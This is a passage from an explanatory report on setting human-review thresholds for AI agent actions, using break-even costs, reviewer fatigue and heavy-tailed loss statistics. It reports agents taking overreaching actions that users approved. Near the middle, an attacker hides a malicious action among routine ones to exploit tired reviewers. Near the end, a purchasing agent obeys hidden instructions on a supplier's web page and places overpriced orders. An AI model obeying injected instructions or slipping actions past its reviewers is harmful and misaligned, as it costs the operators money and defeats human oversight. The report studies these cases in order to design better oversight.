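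The number of actions that two reviewers stop also depends on whether either can block one alone. If either could, the pair in Anthropic's study would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 90%. If a person had to confirm each of the classifier's blocks, and judged no better than the testers did, the pair would have stopped 137, or 13%. People who know that a check has flagged an action may well take more care, but Yan found that this isn't enough. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model passed all seven overreaching actions to the user for a decision, and users approved 46% of them.

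Two-stage review can also happen entirely inside the automated check. Anthropic's classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. The filter missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage then reasons about only the flagged actions. Adding this stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Whether that trade is a good one depends on the stakes. The second stage spares 8.1% of good actions from a wrong block and lets through an extra 10.4% of harmful ones. Leaving aside its running cost, it is worth having when 0.081 times the cost of a wrong block exceeds 0.104 times the expected loss, which means when the expected loss is below about 78% of the cost of a wrong block. For an action with a larger expected loss, the operator would do better to let the fast filter's block stand, or to send the action to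 a person. (The miss rates come from the same 52 cases, so the 78% is very approximate.)

### When reviewers run out of time

So far we have assumed that the operator can buy as many reviews as it wants at a fixed price. When a review team has limited hours, the operator should rank actions by how much loss a review averts per minute of reviewing time, then review them in that order until time runs out.

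Suppose 25 actions are waiting for review and the reviewer has one hour. For simplicity, we treat the reviewer's wages as already paid and ignore other costs.

| | Permission change | Payment | Database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number waiting | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Loss averted per review, q × p × m | $16 | $30 | $60 |
| Minutes per review | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Loss averted per minute | $8 | $6 | $4 |

Starting with the database changes, the most valuable reviews, would use up the hour and avert $240. Ranking by loss averted per minute puts the permission changes and payments first. Reviewing them also takes exactly an hour but averts $420.

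An extra minute would go to the database changes and avert $4. This is the *shadow price* of the reviewer's time, the value of the best use that the operator has to give up. Once the operator adds it to the cost, the break-even rule works again:

q × p × m > c + (shadow price per minute × minutes per review).

At a shadow price of $4 a minute, reviewing a payment takes $20 of reviewer time and averts $30 of harm, so it qualifies. Reviewing a database change takes $60 of time and averts $60 of harm, so it exactly meets the threshold. If the shadow price stays at $4 a minute and another reviewer costs $1 a minute, the operator should hire one.

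The shadow price changes from hour to hour because each new review delays everything behind it in the queue. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model this with tasks that arrive at random and a fixed team of reviewers. The best policy sends a task to a person when the expected loss from automating it is at least the review fee plus the future cost of making the queue one task longer. They prove that this threshold rises with the backlog, so a task that warrants review when the queue is short may not when it is long. If tasks that must be reviewed arrive faster than the team can clear them, then under any threshold either the queue grows without limit or unreviewed tasks break the safety standard.

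In the simulation, the moving threshold cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed one. But the fixed threshold looks poorly chosen, because it left reviewers mostly idle while errors went through. Its average queue was only 0.22 tasks for five reviewers, and its rate of severe errors was 41%. The gain over a sensible fixed threshold is probably much smaller. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

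Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, allow for imperfect review. In their model a reviewer should check an AI system's output when the probability of an error exceeds

congestion cost of reviewer time / (review skill × loss from an escaped error).

This threshold has the same form as the break-even probability c/(q × m), with the congestion cost in place of c and review skill, the rate at which checking removes errors, in place of q. Risky items take longer to check, so when they become more common, the queue lengthens and the congestion cost rises. In one of the paper's examples, this raised the threshold from an 11% chance of error to 33%. So when more of the work is dangerous, reviewers let through items that they would otherwise have checked.

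Wang and Rachev find that when the automated system itself becomes less reliable, the threshold instead falls and more cases go to human reviewers, provided that the added risk outweighs the added congestion. The two results are compatible because in the first case there are more high risk scores but each score means what it did before, while in the second every score corresponds to a larger expected loss.

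### When more review lets more harm through

A backlog delays reviews, and reviewers may also become less reliable as they do more of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. The simulation uses 125 agent actions that Turan labelled by hand, most of them hard to judge. The operator does best by sending an intermediate share of actions to the reviewer, because sending few lets dangerous ones run unchecked, while sending nearly all tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones.

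| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share of actions to review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never against one that sent 26%.

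As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which was not measured in real people. They show that extra review can backfire, but not whether it does in practice.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants watched a simulated radar screen and used a set of rules to label objects as hostile or not. They had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and their accuracy fell as the number rose. A simple model fit the results fairly well. In it, people handled about ten objects properly, at 12 seconds each, and the software labelled the rest at random. If that model is right, people mainly ran out of time, and they judged the objects they did reach about equally well however many there were.

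In a second round with 14 valid participants, Kaza and colleagues compared two policies for choosing which objects to pass to the person: random selection, and ranking by how much a human decision would reduce the expected cost, allowing for the effect of workload on accuracy. Ranking produced clearly lower costs, although people handled a similar number of objects under both policies. This supports ranking and limiting the load, but it provides little evidence for or against Turan's fatigue curve, because the researchers let participants rest between rounds to keep fatigue out of the results.

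The closest thing to a measured fatigue curve is the fall in catch rate from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, and even the initial 17% is far below the rate of Turan's perfect reviewer. As a simplification, suppose a reviewer catches 17% of harms in the first 50 reviews of a session and 5% in the next 50. Reviewing only the riskiest 50 actions stops 17% of their expected loss. Mixing in 50 less risky actions at random lowers the average catch rate to 11%, so the reviewer stops less loss in total unless the added actions carry at least 55% as much expected loss as the original 50. If the operator instead puts the riskiest actions first, the extra reviews don't lower the catch rate on those actions, and each extra review is worth doing as long as it passes the break-even rule at a catch rate of 5%.

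## Estimating how large the rare harms can be

An operator can count harms to estimate p, plant dangerous requests to measure q, and add up the cost of a review to get c. The mean harm, m, is harder to estimate because the losses that affect it most may not have happened yet.

### Why a plain average misleads

Suppose the invented firm runs a three-month pilot, records every loss in the low tier and takes the average. If the tail index is 0.7 and losses are capped at $1 billion, the true mean harm is about $208,000. Harms above $10 million account for 83% of that mean, but only one harm in 631 is that large. At 99 harms a month, a harm of that size occurs about every six months, so 62% of three-month pilots would record none.

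The average loss in those pilots is about $35,000, a sixth of the true mean, and nothing in the records would look wrong. A pilot can also overestimate the mean, since a single harm of $300 million would add about $1 million to the average of its 297 harms.

Extending the pilot helps only slowly. The firm would need 19 months to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harm above $10 million. About 30% of the expected loss comes from harms that reach the cap, which happen once every 13 years on average.

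Averaging evens out extreme values in most data, but it can do the opposite for heavy-tailed losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) proves that when independent losses follow an uncapped Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or below, the average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum.

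### Fitting the tail with the Hill estimator

A better method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. At α = 0.7, one low-tier harm in 20 exceeds about $72,000, so the firm sees roughly five harms that large a month. It can estimate α from how quickly these harms become rarer as they get larger, then use that estimate to extrapolate to losses larger than any it has seen.

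The firm first records the full cost of each harm, not only the part an insurer paid. It then chooses a cutoff and sets aside the losses below it, because small losses may follow a different pattern and be a poor basis for estimating large ones. As a rough guide, Chen and Wang suggest keeping the top 1% to 5% of losses.

The standard tool for the next step is the Hill estimator. If X₁ is the largest loss, X₂ the second largest and so on down to Xₖ, the smallest loss above the cutoff, the estimate is

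α̂ = 1 / [(ln X₁ + ln X₂ + … + ln Xₖ)/k − ln Xₖ].

To estimate α, we divide each of the k losses by the smallest of them, take the natural logarithms of these ratios, average them, and invert the average. This works because, under the Pareto law, the logarithm of the ratio of a loss to the cutoff follows an exponential law with mean 1/α.

Take five losses of $100,000, $200,000, $400,000, $800,000 and $1.6 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the smallest are 0, 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.77. These average 1.39, so the estimate of α is 0.72. If the largest loss had been $16 million, the plain average would have risen from $620,000 to $3.5 million, but the estimate of α would have moved only to 0.54. (Some versions of the formula divide by k − 1 instead of k. That changes the first estimate from 0.72 to 0.58, but makes little difference with 50 losses or more.)

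The standard error is about α/√k. In a year the firm's low tier produces 1,188 harms, and the top 5% of them is 59. If the estimate comes out at exactly 0.7, its standard error is 0.7/√59, or 0.09, and the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.88. Other cutoffs give different intervals:

| Harms used | Cutoff | k | 95% interval for α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $720,000 | 12 | 0.30 to 1.10 |
| Top 5% | $72,000 | 59 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
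| Top 10% | $27,000 | 119 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| All | $1,000 | 1,188 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

The last row is valid only because the example's losses follow the Pareto law down to $1,000. A real operator doesn't know whether its own losses do. A low cutoff gives a narrow interval that may be centred on the wrong value, while a high one leaves too few losses for a useful estimate.

The intervals are approximate. Haeusler and Segers, in *Assessing Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index by Edgeworth Expansions*, derive formulas for how often intervals based on the Hill estimator contain the true index. An equally standard method, which computes the interval for 1/α and inverts it, gives 0.56 to 0.94 for the top 5%. Both methods put α below 1, so the firm can conclude from a year of data that its tail is very heavy.

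If the true index were 1.1, the interval from a year of data would run from 0.82 to 1.38, so the firm couldn't tell whether the uncapped mean was finite. It would need about 465 losses above the cutoff to rule out an index of 1, which would take almost eight years.

### Checking whether the estimate is stable

The usual check is a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every value of k. If the curve has a flat stretch, where adding or removing a few losses hardly changes the estimate, the analyst reads α from it. Chen and Wang's plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta levels off at about 0.85 once the cutoff is near the top 5%. The plot for AT&T's stock data has no flat stretch, so any single estimate would be arbitrary.

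The Hill estimator is also unreliable when losses depend on one another. If one faulty script damages fifty projects in an afternoon, the fifty resulting entries in the firm's records are not independent evidence about how large losses get. The formula α/√k would then make the estimate look more precise than it is.

A second check is to fit a more flexible model, the *generalized Pareto distribution*, to the excess, which is the amount y by which a loss exceeds the cutoff:

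P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β (beta) sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, and as ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential law. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies using this formula by showing that, for a very wide class of loss distributions, the excess over a high enough cutoff approximately follows it. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume a heavy tail in advance, whereas the Hill estimator always returns a positive tail index, even for data with a light tail.

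The generalized Pareto fit is more flexible than the Hill estimator but less precise. With maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. For the firm's 59 losses, the interval for ξ runs from 0.81 to 2.05, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.49 and 1.24. This range includes an index of 1, which the Hill estimator rules out on the same data.

A popular check of the fit, plotting the average excess over a cutoff against the cutoff, fails for the heaviest tails. The points should lie near a straight line if the generalized Pareto distribution fits, but Chen and Wang point out that the plot is no use if the mean is infinite. Even with the cap, one or two losses would dominate the averages in a year of the firm's data.

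### From the tail index to the mean harm

To get from α to m, the firm adds two parts. Harms below the cutoff are common, so it can average those directly. For the harms above a cutoff u, it uses the fitted Pareto law up to the cap M, under which the average is

u × [1 + ((M/u)^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)], for α other than 1.

With α = 0.7, u = $72,000 and M = $1 billion, the average harm above the cutoff is about $4 million. Since 5% of harms are above the cutoff, they contribute $202,000 to the mean. The other 95% of harms contribute $6,000.

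Because α is uncertain, so is the mean harm, m. It is about $730,000 if α is 0.52 and $74,000 if α is 0.88, the two ends of the Hill interval. The whole range is above $62,500, the mean harm at which a $5 review of a low-tier action breaks even, but the range is valid only if the firm has guessed the cap correctly.

Although its range is tenfold, this method depends far less on the luck of the pilot than a plain average does. In three-month pilots with no harm above $10 million, the Hill estimate from the top 5% of losses centres on about 0.79. Combined with the cap, that gives a mean harm of about $120,000, which is still too low but much closer to the true $208,000 than the plain average of $35,000. With only 15 losses above the cutoff, the estimate will vary a lot from pilot to pilot, but the firm could at least tell from most pilots that the tail is heavy.

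### Tail indices from other fields

An operator with too few losses of its own can look at published tail indices, many of which Chen and Wang collect. In the table below, the cyber figure comes from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020), the banking figure from Moscadelli (2004), the figure for information technology projects from Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022), and the fraud figure from Cheynel and colleagues (2024).

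| Kind of loss | Tail index | A loss ten times as large is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 |
| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| Bank operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | 5 to 16 |
| Largest cost overruns in IT projects | can be 1 or below | 10 or less |

These figures are less certain than they look. Moscadelli analyzed more than 40,000 bank losses in eight business lines, and the estimates for six lines were below 1. According to Chen and colleagues, only two of those six were significantly below 1. For the fraud study, Chen and colleagues report an index of 1 from its theoretical model, whereas Chen and Wang report an estimate of 0.65.

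The cyber losses are probably the closest to what an agent could do to a company's systems. In *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024) fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a high cutoff in a commercial database of individual companies' dollar losses. They describe an infinite mean as typical of cyber losses. They also tested whether knowing the type of cyber event improves forecasts of a loss's size, using five years of data at a time to forecast the next. Forecasts using the real types were often no better than forecasts using randomly assigned ones, though the test had limited power to detect a difference. Event types were more useful for predicting how often losses occur. If the same holds for agents, an operator should estimate p separately for each kind of action but may do better to pool losses from all kinds when estimating the tail.

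More recent data on company losses support the same conclusion. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, reports figures from a Verizon study of 69,683 cyber insurance claims. Half of the claims from large enterprises exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. A Pareto law through those two points has a tail index of about 0.69. This is a crude estimate, because the median provides little information about the tail. Insurance payments also stop at the policy limit, which can make the tail look lighter than it is. Cyberwrite, which sells risk models to insurers, compared the claims with 26 documented incidents and found losses up to 140 times the benchmark for top claims. It has a commercial interest in that result, and 26 well-known incidents are unlikely to be typical.

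In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (September 2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues also start from insurance claims, but they measure the size of an event by the number of organisations that filed a claim, weighted to allow for years with fewer claims. They used a language model to find claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause, such as a flaw in widely used software, which produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each. A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted the sizes well, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

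The extrapolation to very large events is much less certain. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, should occur every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years. A log-normal distribution, in which the most extreme events are rarer, fitted slightly better, though not significantly. The tail index of 0.74 describes the number of victims, not dollars. If an event's cost rises more slowly than that number, say as its 0.8 power, the tail index for dollars would be 0.74/0.8, or about 0.93.

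None of these figures applies directly to one firm's agents. The databases mix companies of very different sizes, and company sizes have a tail index of about 1. Part of the heavy tail may therefore come from differences between companies, and a single company's losses could have a lighter tail. A firm can also limit what its agents can access, whereas an attacker looks for the most valuable target. But an agent with broad permissions works much faster than a bank clerk and may do a lot of damage before anyone notices. A firm with no estimate of its own could reasonably try values across the published range, roughly 0.6 to 1.2, but would need good evidence before assuming an index as high as 3.

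### What loss data exist for AI

Nobody appears to have published a tail index for losses caused by AI agents. The closest source is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which discusses insurability and has a section on "signs of thickening tails". It estimates that from 2023 to 2025 AI incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The largest losses seem to have grown over a similar period. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies have followed.

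Trout and colleagues conclude that the loss distribution could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the largest losses. They warn that the incident data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions.

The examples of growing losses don't establish that the tail is thickening, because the largest loss tends to rise with the number of losses. Under a Pareto law, the largest of n losses grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). After two years of doubling, there are four times as many incidents a year. If α stayed at 0.7, the largest loss of the year would typically be about seven times as large. We would therefore expect ever larger cases even if the tail was already heavy and has not changed. To show that it is thickening, researchers would also need the sizes of the ordinary losses.

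Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) state in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that no histories of settled insurance claims for AI agents exist yet. They want to price insurance for each task an agent does, using a record of its actions. Their system scores each action, mostly by how hard it is to reverse, and combines the scores with facts about the customer to estimate the probability and size of a loss. They base the dollar scale on 31 public cases.

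Experts who checked 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295 without changes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the labels but not the dollar amounts. In a test on 1,000 real records of coding agents, stepping in before the riskiest actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, though that figure depends on the assumed severities. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence about which policies do better, not as prices an insurer could charge.

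Waiting for more data may not solve the problem. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, and that new uses and weaknesses appear on a similar timescale. An operator that needed eight years of losses to estimate its tail index precisely would combine records from agents that had little in common.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

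For language models, researchers have made more progress in estimating the other factor in the expected loss, the harm probability p. A test of a thousand requests is unlikely to reveal a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. Extreme value theory can help here too, because a model's near misses carry information about its rare failures, much as losses of $100,000 do about losses of $10 million.

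*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests is to produce a harmful output. The researchers first measure each test request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces a harmful output. This can be above zero even for a request that the model almost always refuses. They then convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). Theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to make the prediction.

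Their main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test requests.

| | Tail method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, riskiest request | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
| Forecasts that were too low, riskiest request | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of requests above a danger level | 0.8 powers of ten | 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten |

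The log-normal method does worse because, as with the plain average in the firm's pilot, the many ordinary cases determine the result, and they provide little information about the extremes. The tail method's errors are still large, averaging 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of 10, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Those misses mostly concern very small probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Errors shrank as the test set grew. With 900 test requests and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10.

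Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment requests from the same source, so their results don't show how well the method would work with new kinds of users or attackers who adapt. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken a great many samples.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives such answers far more often. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with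 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

The study also shows that a single test can be misleading. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked each one once. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one request to another model, Phi-4, a paraphrase that kept the meaning raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

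To forecast the worst case, Angell and colleagues use a simple formula. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose chance of harm is at most τ, then the probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

(The same reasoning gives the pilot result. The chance that all 297 harms stay below $10 million is (1 − 1/631)²⁹⁷, or 62%.) They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst case in the other 70%. This test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the one used for the forecast, and the random split left paraphrases of most requests in both. The experiments also used single replies from models that don't reason step by step, whereas an agent may do harm through a long series of actions.

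Neither method estimates how severe the harm would be. An operator with a forecast that an agent will delete the wrong files once in 100,000 tasks still wouldn't know whether those files are worth $1,000 or $10 million. The operator could estimate the expected loss by multiplying the forecast probability by the mean harm from a fitted tail distribution, but the errors would multiply too. If the probability is off by a factor of six and the mean harm by a factor of three, the expected loss could be off by a factor of 18.

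## Checking whether low-tier actions carry most of the expected loss

The invented firm spends its whole review budget on 10,000 actions a month and leaves the other 990,000 unreviewed. To find out which tier carries most of its expected loss, it can multiply three numbers for each tier and compare the results.

### The dominance test

Let N be the number of actions in a tier each month. The tier's expected loss is then N × p × m, and the low tier *dominates* when

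N × p × m in the low tier > N × p × m in the high tier.

Without review, the firm's high-tier actions would cause an expected loss of 10,000 × 5% × $2,000, or $1 million a month. The low tier produces 99 harms a month, so its expected loss is larger than the high tier's when its mean harm exceeds $1 million/99, or about $10,100.

A high-tier action is 500 times as likely to do harm as a low-tier one, but the low tier has 99 times as many actions. The high tier therefore produces 500 harms for every 99 in the low tier, so low-tier harms need to be only about five times as large on average as high-tier harms to account for most of the loss.

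This comparison treats both tiers as unreviewed, but reviewers stop 80% of the high tier's harms, which leaves an expected loss of $200,000 there. The low tier therefore accounts for most of the expected loss once its mean harm exceeds about $2,020, slightly above the high-tier average of $2,000. An operator who wants to know where its current losses come from should use this lower threshold. It should also expect that as review improves, the high tier's share of the loss will shrink and the low tier will more often account for most of it.

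### The mean harm under a loss cap

The firm knows every number in the test except the low tier's mean harm, which it can calculate from the Pareto law with a cap. The mean is the sum, over every dollar up to the cap M, of the chance that a harm is large enough to include that dollar. For example, the 50,000th dollar adds the chance that a harm is at least $50,000, because only harms of that size include it.

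Every harm includes the first θ dollars, which contribute θ to the mean. Beyond that, the chance of a harm exceeding x is (θ/x)^α, so

m = θ + ∫ (θ/x)^α dx, with x running from θ to M.

Solving the integral gives the formula used earlier for harms above a cutoff, with θ as the cutoff:

m = θ × [1 + ((M/θ)^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α)].

(At α = 1, the fraction becomes ln(M/θ).) For the firm, M/θ is 1 million. With α = 0.7, raising that to the power 0.3 gives 63.1. Subtracting 1, dividing by 0.3 and adding 1 gives 208, so the mean harm is $208,000. Since one low-tier action in 10,000 does harm, the expected loss per action is $20.80.

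| Tail index α | Mean harm, m | Expected loss per low-tier action | Low tier's expected loss a month | Its share if nobody reviews either tier | Its share with the high tier reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | $0.15 | $148,500 | 13% | 43% |
| 1.5 | $2,998 | $0.30 | $297,000 | 23% | 60% |
| 1.1 | $8,488 | $0.85 | $840,000 | 46% | 81% |
| 0.7 | $208,000 | $20.80 | $20.6 million | 95% | 99% |

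If nobody reviews either tier, the low tier carries most of the expected loss when the tail index α is below about 1.07. If the high tier is reviewed, that threshold rises to about 1.98. Most published indices for cyber and operational losses are well under 1.98, so if the firm's losses are similar, most of its remaining expected loss comes from the unreviewed low-tier actions.

Without the cap, the mean would be infinite whenever α is 1 or less, and the break-even rule would justify reviewing every action at any price. The classic example, which Chen and Wang discuss, is the St. Petersburg paradox. A lottery pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its average payout is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the bank running the lottery can pay at most $1 billion, the average payout falls to about $31.

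### Why dominance does not settle the matter

A tier can account for most of the loss and still not be worth reviewing, because the loss may be spread over too many actions. At α = 1.1, the low tier accounts for 81% of the firm's remaining loss, but reviewing one low-tier action costs $5 and prevents 68 cents of loss on average. Reviewing the whole tier would cost $4.95 million a month and prevent about $670,000 of loss.

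At α = 0.7, each review prevents $16.64 of loss, and reviewing the whole tier would save about $11.5 million a month after costs. Reviewing the whole tier saves money only when the tail index is below about 0.82, the value at which the mean harm equals the break-even figure of $62,500.

This break-even index depends on the other assumptions, including the cap and the share of harms that reviewers catch. It is 0.76 if the cap is $100 million and 0.86 if the cap is $10 billion. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of harms, like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, it would fall to about 0.65, so review would lose money even at an index of 0.7.

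A year of records may not be enough to tell whether the index is above or below 0.82. An estimate of 0.7 would answer the question, provided the firm had the cap right. But if the true index is 0.8, the true mean harm is about $75,000 and review is worthwhile, yet a typical interval from the top 5% of losses would run from 0.6 to 1.0, which corresponds to mean harms from about $300,000 down to $28,000. Even if the firm knew that the Pareto law held down to $1,000 and could therefore use all 1,188 harms, the interval would still include 0.82.

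A simple average would be more misleading. At α = 0.7, most three-month pilots record no harm above $10 million, and their average is about $35,000. That is enough to show that the low tier carries most of the expected loss, but it would wrongly make reviewing that tier look like a waste of money.

The firm can also review only part of the low tier. Suppose that at α = 1.1, 5% of low-tier actions account for 80% of the tier's expected loss. Each of those 49,500 actions has an expected loss of about $13.60, well above the $6.25 needed to justify a review. Moving them to the high tier would cost $247,500 a month and prevent about $538,000 of loss. When the low tier carries most of the expected loss, the firm therefore has good reason to look for such a group, even if it can't review the whole tier.

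### What a heavier tail changes

For an operator that cares only about average cost, the tail affects the threshold only through the mean harm. A heavier tail usually comes with a larger mean because the smallest harm is held fixed, at $1,000 in the table above. If the mean is held fixed instead, a heavier tail doesn't change the threshold.

For example, a Pareto law with α = 3 has the same $8,488 mean as the firm's law at α = 1.1 if the smallest harm is $5,659. The two kinds of loss look very different:

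| | α = 1.1, harms from $1,000 | α = 3, harms from $5,659 |
|---|---|---|
| Median harm | $1,878 | $7,130 |
| Share of expected loss from harms above $1 million | 35% | almost none |
| Mean harm | $8,488 | $8,488 |
| Loss that one review prevents | 68 cents | 68 cents |

A $5 review isn't worth its cost in either case. So an operator that knows the mean loss gains nothing by adding a margin for the heavy tail, unless it is risk-averse and would pay to avoid a single very large loss.

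In practice, the operator rarely knows the mean. If α = 3, a month of records would give a good estimate, but if α = 1.1, a third of the expected loss comes from harms that occur about once every 20 months. The heavy tail makes the right threshold harder to find but doesn't change the rule for setting it.

### When reviewers miss the largest harms

The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch 80% of harms whatever their size. If they are worse at spotting the largest ones, a lower threshold may achieve very little.

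At α = 0.7, harms above $10 million account for 83% of the expected loss. If reviewers caught 80% of the smaller harms but none of the larger ones, review would prevent only 13% of the expected loss. Each $5 review would save $2.77, instead of the $16.64 it would save if they caught 80% of harms of every size, so reviewing the low tier would lose money. A test that counted harms would not reveal this, because only one harm in 631 is above $10 million and the measured catch rate would still be almost 80%.

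Reviewers would only need to catch about 13% of the harms above $10 million for review of the whole tier to break even. When the firm tests its reviewers, it should therefore plant some requests that imitate its worst possible harms and weight the results by the size of the loss.

People may not recognise such cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident even as they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault. Turan found only moderate agreement among reviewers about how risky 125 agent actions were, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither result concerns multimillion-dollar harms, so they don't show that people miss the largest harms more often than small ones. But a dangerous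 action is most likely to end up in the low tier when it looks ordinary.

### How one fault becomes a large loss

A large loss can come from one fault that repeats across thousands of small actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable. The agent obeys and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed one bad order.

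The overcharge is at most about 8,300 rupees per order, so the expected loss on any single order would be hard to use as a reason to review it. The important review is the first, because catching the fault there prevents the other 39 overcharges.

Suppose 10,000 actions will run the same script, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that would do $100 of damage in each action. The expected loss per action is 10 cents, too little to justify a $5 review. But the expected loss across all 10,000 actions is $1,000, so reviewing the script once before it runs prevents $800 of expected loss at a catch rate of 0.8. An operator should therefore apply the break-even rule to whatever the actions have in common, such as a script, a set of instructions or a configuration file.

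Repetition can also produce a heavy tail from harms that are individually small. Suppose the number of actions a fault affects keeps doubling until someone notices, with a 50% chance of noticing before each doubling. Half of all faults then double at least once, a quarter at least twice, and an eighth at least three times. The chance of exceeding a given size halves each time the size doubles, which is the Pareto law with α = 1.

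More generally, if a share s of faults survives each doubling unnoticed, then s = 2^(−α). To produce the four tail indices in the example, the operator would have to catch the following share of faults at each doubling:

| Tail index α | Share of faults caught at each doubling |
|---|---|
| 3 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 65% |
| 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 38% |

This simplified model shows how the tail can depend on how fast a fault spreads compared with how fast people find it. If the fault instead affected the same number of actions every hour, losses would follow an exponential distribution, which has a light tail. They could still be large, but their average would be much easier to estimate.

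Errors by AI agents do seem to lead to more errors. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, reports that in 38 of 152 cases an unnoticed error carried on into the agent's later actions. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether past errors help to predict later ones. They compared two models of when errors occur, one of which raised the predicted rate after each error and let the effect fade. That model made better predictions on new data from both of their sources:

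- From records of 163 coding-agent sessions, they held back 78, which contained 52 errors, to test the models.
- In a benchmark of agents with conflicting goals, they used 950 runs with 9,017 decisions, of which 270 were failures.

Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and the error labels are provisional. The results also don't prove that one error causes the next, since some sessions may be harder than others. But errors only need to predict later errors to be useful for setting a threshold. At α = 1.1, reviewing a low-tier action becomes worthwhile once its harm probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 7.4 in 10,000. If the risk is that high after an error, an operator could lower the threshold for that session and raise it again once the risk subsides. Yan and colleagues' model assumes that clustering makes harms more frequent but no larger.

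Darapaneni and colleagues build propagation directly into the choice of how many actions to review. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, c the cost of a review, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any propagation. The average cost per action is

c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa),

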